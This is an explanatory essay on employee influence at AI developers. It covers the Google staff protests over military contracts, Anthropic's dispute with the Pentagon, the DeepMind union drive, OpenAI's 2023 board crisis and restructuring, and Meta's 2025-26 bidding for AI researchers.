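Staff pressure probably decided the outcome. Management had sought the contract and defended it, and no important customer or regulator was pressing Google to drop it. But Google had little to lose by giving way. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, although The Intercept published internal emails in which managers hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google could also finish the work and leave without breaking any agreement.

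In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* attributes the withdrawal to employee protest. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The missing certifications suggest that Google might well have lost the bid anyway.

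Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the military with the Maven Smart System, which helps personnel identify potential targets. The protests changed Google's actions but appear to have had little effect on the technology the Pentagon obtained.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract forbids either company to shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. The newsletter HR NEWS describes an email in which a Google lawyer warned before the bid that the contract would be non-negotiable and favour the government.

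These terms made a repeat of 2018 much harder. Even if staff had persuaded Pichai that Nimbus was wrong, he could not have ended it without breaking the contract.

How Israel's military uses the service is disputed. Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In 2024 TIME described an unsigned draft agreement under which Google charged Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting, but found no evidence that the ministry used Google's cloud to choose targets.

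On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. No Tech for Apartheid, the protesters' campaign, puts the total at about 50. Google said the people it fired had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel unsafe, but some of them said that many of those fired had never entered the buildings. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law. HR NEWS found no public report of an outcome.

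Google punished protesters in 2024 after tolerating them in 2018, but this may reflect a difference in their methods. Most of the Maven protesters signed a petition, while the protesters it punished in 2024 had occupied offices. About 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and there are no reports that it dismissed the employees for signing.

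In February 2025 Alphabet removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In a co-written post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The pledge, which lasted less than seven years, had been the protesters' most important gain from 2018, but it was company policy, so management could withdraw it on its own.

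### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

A year later, Anthropic's management refused military terms that it disliked, though the company did not oppose military work. *The Washington Post* reported that US military systems used its model Claude to sort data and identify potential targets (reprinted in News India Times as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). Anthropic had also entered a Pentagon contest to build software for directing swarms of drones by voice, but the Pentagon did not select it. The Korean reporter 김 writes in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철수* that the company believed its entry stayed within the limits set by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

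Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of commercial AI. Officials argued that US law and military procedure would still bind them, but under these terms the supplier could not add its own limits.

When Anthropic wouldn't give way, the Pentagon barred it from all defence work in February 2026. It also told the military and every defence contractor to stop using Anthropic's products, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). That label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Amodei said officials had also threatened to make Anthropic remove its limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production.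 He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Unlike other customers, a government that stops buying from a developer can order thousands of other companies to stop too. For a developer whose other customers also do defence work, that order is more frightening than losing the government's own business, but it has legal limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the punishment. In April an appeals court in Washington let part of it stand while the case continued.

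Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter in March against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. If all the leading developers had ruled out both uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits or do without the best models. But the Pentagon needed only one developer to agree, which put it in the same strong position as an owner of compute who needs only one of several researchers. OpenAI had already signed a contract for classified work soon after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was confident the contract would prevent mass surveillance in the United States and lethal autonomous weapons.

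*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's later attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The article doesn't say what they objected to, and it mentions no completed deal. The researchers may have made it harder for Amodei to retreat, but he had taken the same position publicly, so the episode is poor evidence that they changed the company's policy.

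By October 2026, when that article appeared, neither side had clearly won. The government had not publicly forced Anthropic to accept its terms, but it had obtained similar technology from Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic lost its defence business but still grew very fast. A smaller developer, or one that depended more on defence contractors, probably could not have held out so long.

### Google's classified contract, April 2026

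Google had entered the same drone contest, which offered up to $100 million, and got past the first round. It withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg saw, but told the Pentagon that it lacked the resources. Management was evidently still willing to turn down some military work, at least when it could do so quietly and rivals could do the work instead.

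On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, because Google would not be able to see or stop what the military did on a secret network. Many worked at DeepMind, and Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reports that more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Google signed the classified contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

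The deal amended an existing contract. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) values the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies at up to $200 million and describes the new permission as covering "any lawful government purpose". The contract contains limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, complained that these limits were aspirations and that Google "can't veto usage".

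Google's terms were reportedly looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Google's staff had therefore failed to win even the protections that OpenAI said it had. Management told them in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

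### Resignations and the DeepMind union

Several employees resigned. A Google director left in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner left the same month and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that current models were not robust enough for military use and that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using them.

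Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on moving electricity through power grids more efficiently. She returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and spent about eight months trying to get colleagues and managers to discuss Nimbus. When Google announced the Pentagon contract in April 2026, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea".

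She got one concession. Her employment contract forbade her to criticise Google for life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway. Within weeks a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Google had also removed the lifelong part of the clause from new recruits' contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, but current staff still want it out of theirs. British law already protects whistleblowers who speak in the public interest, so Google may have given up little. Like the physicists in 1946, she had more success changing the rules on scientists than changing how their work was used.

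Other DeepMind employees sought lasting influence through a union. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, though nobody polled the rest of the staff. Their aims included ending the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, restoring the weapons pledge, creating an independent ethics body and securing an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined the request on 20 May but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

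The talks went badly. A CWU officer said management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot and require an employer to recognise a union. About 1,000 employees would be covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), or 1,200, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

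Even a large majority might not give staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday. British law supports this, because when a union wins recognition through the committee, the employer has to negotiate only those subjects unless it agrees to more. A right to refuse certain work might be easier to present as an employment matter than a demand that Google leave Israel.

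A recognised union could still make a strike easier to organise. The CWU said in May that its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. In October Liguori said that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike that year.

### Why the 2018 protest worked better

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Just over 600 |
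| Rough share of Alphabet's employees | 5% | 0.3% |
| Value of the contract | $9 million at first | Up to $200 million |
| What the staff wanted | No renewal, and no warfare technology | No classified work |
| What Google did | Let the contract lapse and adopted limits | Signed |

The shares are based on about 85,000 employees in 2018 and 190,000 in 2026. The protest had clearly shrunk by 2026, but the shares exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the Maven petition circulated for weeks after staff learned of an existing contract, while the 2026 organisers were trying to act before Google signed an imminent deal.

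The looser labour market probably explains some of this. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. In July 2026 more than 4,500 workers signed a petition for better protection against layoffs, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće Googleovih radnika traže zaštitu od otkaza zbog procvata umjetne inteligencije*. That is about seven times as many as signed the letter on classified work. People who fear for their jobs are less likely to resign on principle, and the 2024 dismissals gave them another reason for caution. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation, which Google says its policies forbid.

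Staff also disagreed among themselves. Liguori told The Intercept that military use in general was much more controversial inside DeepMind than mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. She said many of her colleagues accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. A letter rejecting all classified work was bound to lose some people who would have signed a narrower one.

Even at $200 million, the contract would equal about 0.05% of the more than $400 billion that Alphabet took in during 2025. Google may have cared less about this money than about the government business that could follow, for which it competes with Amazon and Microsoft.

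Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, an argument that Fortune (2026) says management didn't have during Maven. Yet rivals were willing to do military work in 2018 too, and Palantir took over much of Maven. Competition meant that a refusal would achieve little in either case, but Google still refused in 2018.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was new. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and put up with some angry politicians. In 2026 its managers had just seen Anthropic lose all its defence business for demanding limits, and they could reasonably fear the same. But this threat can't fully explain the change, because Google had removed its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Management seems to have decided by early 2025 to seek more military work, and the treatment of Anthropic then made a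 reversal much more expensive.

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct power and had won by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. If so, the protesters needed to cause far more trouble in 2026 than in 2018, with fewer people.

They might have succeeded if the people Google most needed had threatened to leave. Organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that the lab hasn't laid anyone off in years, though organisers have an obvious reason to stress their leverage. The best-known people who left don't seem to have been the hardest to replace. Liguori worked on power grids and Turner on AI safety, and neither was leading the training of Gemini. The letter's senior signatories may have been harder to replace, but a signature hurts an employer much less than a resignation, and most of them appear to have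 stayed.

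## The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, about nine in ten employees threatened to leave together. The board agreed to take him back the next day. By contrast, few of the researchers Google most needed seem to have threatened to leave in 2026.

### The board's powers

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both and could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or any other investor (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). A majority of directors could also add or remove a director, so the board answered only to itself.

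Investors had few rights. They had no board seats, and OpenAI capped their profits at 100 times their investment, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

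Altman presented this arrangement as a safeguard. In a June 2023 interview, he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

The board then had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, so Sutskever and the outsiders formed a majority. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman.

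### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November those four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out just before the public did. Brockman resigned that day, and three others followed, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

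Investors spent the weekend lobbying for Altman's return. Murati wanted him back too, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

Some OpenAI employees stayed up all night debating what to do, according to Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. In a letter to the board on Monday, they wrote that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised every OpenAI employee a job. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

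Reports of how many people signed differ, probably because signatures kept arriving. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 of roughly 770 employees, while South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) said the agency couldn't independently confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI.

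Sutskever signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, but the three outsiders still outnumbered him on the board. The board, however, was running out of people to lead the company. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board had also discussed a merger with Anthropic, without reaching a deal.

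Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined him along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The staff got most of what they had demanded, though they had wanted every director to leave.

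### Why the board gave way

Pressure from investors alone doesn't explain the reversal. They lobbied all weekend, and the board appointed Shear anyway. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture investors had little leverage and "no actual control". The board gave way only after Microsoft had offered jobs and the staff had threatened to take them.

Money helps explain why so many people signed. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which would have made many of them rich. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, so the sale could affect their decision only by making the staff more determined.

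Sutskever had shares in OpenAI, which he valued at around $7 billion in 2026, according to Calcalist. He testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Saving the company also meant saving his own fortune, so his testimony can't show which mattered more to him.

Microsoft had influence because OpenAI depended on it for money and computing power. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* calls Microsoft the most influential stakeholder in OpenAI, although it had no board seat. Nadella could have threatened the board directly with the loss of computing power. There is no public evidence that he did, and he said that week that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership.

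Satya Nadella's offer to hire OpenAI's staff put more pressure on the board than his control of the data centres did. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and the machines to run them, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. If they had instead scattered among Google, Anthropic and a dozen start-ups, they would have lost their colleagues, their models and perhaps a year of work.

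The offer also made it harder for the directors to defend holding out. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. A director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous could reasonably prefer no OpenAI to a badly run one. But if nearly all the staff moved to Microsoft, they would build much the same systems for a company with no nonprofit board above it.

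The staff's threat to leave was therefore probably decisive, helped by Microsoft's offer to hire them. If Microsoft had hired only Altman, Brockman and a few others, Shear would still have had enough staff to run OpenAI. The directors might also have waited for the staff to calm down if no single employer had been willing to take them all.

### Was the threat a bluff?

Later accounts suggest that few employees wanted to work for Microsoft. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that employees considered it large and slow, and that one described the threat as a bluff that had worked. Long-serving employees with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and called colleagues to urge them to sign. These recollections were anonymous and given after the outcome was known, when it was easy for employees to say they would never have gone.

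Toner gave a similar account on a podcast in May 2024. She said employees had heard they had only two choices, Altman's immediate return or the collapse of the company. She said some had also seen him retaliate against critics, and feared what he would do if he returned and learned they hadn't supported him. If she is right, fewer people were enthusiastic about him than the 700 signatures suggest. But she was also explaining her own defeat, and would naturally prefer to think the staff were frightened or misinformed.

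The threat could work even if many signatories would have stayed. A developer that lost a third of its researchers in one week, including the people who knew how to train its next model, would have been in serious trouble. The directors had to guess how many would leave, with almost no time to find out.

Employees also had unusually little to lose by leaving. With Altman gone, the share sale seemed to be off whether they stayed or left, and the shares of those who stayed would lose even more value as colleagues departed. Each new signature therefore gave the remaining employees another reason to sign. In terms of the earlier Shapley example, the researchers bargained as a group while two owners of compute wanted them. A single engineer who resigned in protest would have had neither advantage, and OpenAI could have replaced her.

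### The case against Altman

The public learned much more about the directors' reasons from Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He claims that Altman and Brockman abandoned the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of money. The case came to trial in California in spring 2026.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, which he put into a 52-page document for the board. He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman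 attributed the dispute to "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Murati and Sutskever had both founded rival AI companies by the time they testified, so they had some reason to criticise Altman. But Sutskever also had a stake of about $7 billion in OpenAI, and his willingness to give testimony that could damage the company makes his account more credible.

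The directors didn't show this evidence to the staff in 2023. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about their complaint either, and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. A fuller explanation might have divided the staff. But Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, still worked to bring Altman back. Fortune (2026) describes texts that she and Altman exchanged while he was out of office, which became one of the trial's best-known exhibits.

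The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They criticised the directors for acting in a hurry and giving Altman no chance to answer.

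Toner and McCauley thought safety mattered more than WilmerHale's findings imply. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her complaint was largely that they could not oversee safety if they couldn't trust what he told them. Her account doesn't directly contradict WilmerHale's, since a board can lose trust in an executive without objecting to any particular product.

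### What the staff didn't ask for

The signatories accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They asked for a different board and the return of their former bosses. They did not ask for a seat on the board or for influence over which models OpenAI trained, how it tested them or when it released them. After Altman returned, they had no more formal control than before.

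Veblen had hoped that technicians would stop work together to take industry away from its owners. OpenAI's technicians also threatened to stop work together, but they sided with the investors against a board whose outside members had no money invested in the company.

Employees who wanted OpenAI to change direction had much less success. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

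John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Miles Brundage, who had advised on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, left in October. There is no public evidence that any of these departures stopped a release. People left at different times and for different employers, so OpenAI never faced losing all of them at once.

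One researcher's departure led OpenAI to change its rules on criticism by former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although he thought he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Equity had helped unite the staff behind Altman in November, but by that spring it also gave his critics a reason to keep quiet. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI stopped using them, released most former employees from theirs and let people keep their shares.

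### The 2025 recapitalisation

Many outsiders concluded in 2023 that the nonprofit had never really controlled the company. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. The consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit business now effectively controlled the nonprofit.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. That December, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in those states and could have sued to stop the plan. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring, so OpenAI needed to avoid a long fight. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*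 (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year. By the time it ended, the attorneys general had preserved the powers that the nonprofit's directors had failed to use successfully in 2023. OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company, OpenAI Group.

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the shareholdings when the deal closed in October 2025.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Main rights |
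|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years | Appoints every director, can remove any of them, and oversees safety |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Votes as a shareholder and can use OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | Vote as shareholders |

The Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Critics at Not For Private Gain worry in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the right to extra shares gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might benefit from caution.

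Shareholders can now remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, which investors could not do in 2023. Without the Foundation, the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carried one vote and the holdings stayed as they were at closing, they could reach two-thirds only if Microsoft and most of the rest agreed.

In November 2023 the new board gave Microsoft an observer seat, which let it attend meetings but not vote, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*. Microsoft gave up the seat the following July, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. In 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of cloud computing from it, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft now has a large vote in OpenAI, which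 is also a very large customer, but OpenAI can more easily buy computing power elsewhere.

The Foundation's strongest power over the technology belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When directors of OpenAI Group decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

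The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He didn't say which models or why. A few part-time directors had apparently affected when models were released, which the 700 signatories of 2023 never tried to do.

It is unclear how closely the committee can watch the company. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that Taylor had called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" in court. Paul Christiano, an experienced alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of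 AI to an acceptable level.

### Who could dismiss Altman now

Altman is harder to dismiss than he was in 2023, when a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Since October 2025, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors have to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The newsletter takes this from an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk.

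The old board would have met this requirement, since all three outside directors voted against Altman. The larger board makes agreement harder. OpenAI Group had six outside directors after the recapitalisation, and David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined them in July 2026. With eight outside directors, a dismissal needs six votes, so any three of them can block it.

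The Foundation could in principle get around them by first replacing OpenAI Group's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be removing themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as mostly deferring to Altman. The agreement with California required OpenAI to have a second director, besides Kolter, serving only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. One or two independent directors might ask better questions, but they couldn't outvote the rest.

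A stock market listing might change the rules again. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that a listing could come in 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive it. Even if those powers survive, any board that dismissed Altman would have to persuade the staff to stay. Employees who could sell their shares on the open market would no longer depend on a single private sale that might collapse without him, but they would still lose money if his dismissal lowered the share price.

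## The bidding for AI researchers since 2025

In 2023, OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. In summer 2025, Meta began making offers to individual researchers at OpenAI and other developers, some reportedly worth more than $100 million. Very few employees in any industry have had so much bargaining power over pay, but there is much less evidence that these researchers gained a say in what their employers build.

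### Meta's campaign

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares give him most of the votes at Meta, could spend heavily to catch up without needing other shareholders' support. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that he was personally recruiting for a new team of about 50 people and planned to pay up to $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

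Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Lutz (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* that other recruits included Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* recounts that Zuckerberg visited candidates at home, sometimes with homemade soup, and recruited the OpenAI researchers Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung.

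Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered many of his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (2025). Lucas Beyer, who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied getting such a bonus. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees at a meeting that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*, 2025). He did say, however, that Meta had offered some people $100 million in total compensation, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. An employee normally gets a signing bonus at the start but has to stay for years to collect the rest of the compensation.

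OpenAI and Meta both had reasons not to be fully accurate. Altman could make Meta look desperate and the people who stayed at OpenAI look loyal. Meta didn't want its other engineers asking for the same pay.

Most of the other figures came from people who spoke anonymously to *Wired*, Bloomberg or *The Wall Street Journal*. The Decoder (2025) and TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) repeat the two figures *Wired* published.

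| Reported offer | Who reported it | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first | *Wired*, in The Decoder | Reports misrepresented the packages |
| More than $200 million over several years, to Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models | Bloomberg, in Lutz | No known denial |
| $200 million to over $1 billion over several years, to several people at the start-up Thinking Machines | *Wired*, in TechRepublic | It approached only "a handful" of people and made one sizeable offer |
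| Up to $1.5 billion over six years, to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines | *The Wall Street Journal* | The description was inaccurate |

Even the smaller figures are unusually large. For comparison, the median chief executive of a large listed American company received $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and Lutz puts the median pay of a research scientist at Meta at about $400,000.

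Such offers can still make commercial sense, and they are so high partly because compute is so expensive. Fifty packages of $100 million would cost $5 billion, while Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion. A researcher who made $10 billion worth of Meta's computing equipment 2% more productive would save the company $200 million, roughly what Pang reportedly got.

Several of Meta's recruits didn't stay long. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within about a month. Tulloch turned Meta down in summer 2025, joined that October and left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he waited to leave until Meta had launched its Muse family of open models, and that his reasons were unclear. Jiahui Yu, whose pay package was reportedly worth up to $100 million, left after 14 months, according to VietTimes' *Vì sao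 hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta*.

Meta's models got much better. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score, gave Llama 4 Maverick 18 points and Muse Spark, the new group's first model, 52 when it came out in April 2026. The best models then scored 57. But Meta had also nearly doubled its capital spending in 2025, so the improvement can't all be credited to the recruits. As of November 2026, Meta had still not held the record on Epoch AI's index.

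### What a refusal shows

Everyone Meta approached at Thinking Machines in summer 2025 initially refused to join. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* attributes this to doubts about Meta's leadership and a wish for research autonomy. Money could also have been a reason to stay. Investors had valued the start-up at $12 billion, so a co-founder's 5% stake would have been worth $600 million on paper, and far more if the company succeeded.

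The same problem arises at Anthropic. Meta reportedly offered several Anthropic employees tens of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei refused to match the offers, saying this would be unfair to other employees, and many of those with offers stayed, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the average stake of its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimate that 598 non-founder employees held over $100 million each. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, but employees who believed in the mission probably also expected their shares to become valuable.

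Jacob Coxon's case is easier to interpret, because he would have stayed longer if he had only wanted money. According to ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*, he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and gave up his equity, which would have vested two months later.

Researchers themselves mention computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue their own approach, according to an Axios report cited in Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). The Decoder reports that some OpenAI employees doubted they would have as much influence at Meta. People who turn down money for that reason value influence and believe they have some, though that belief may be wrong.

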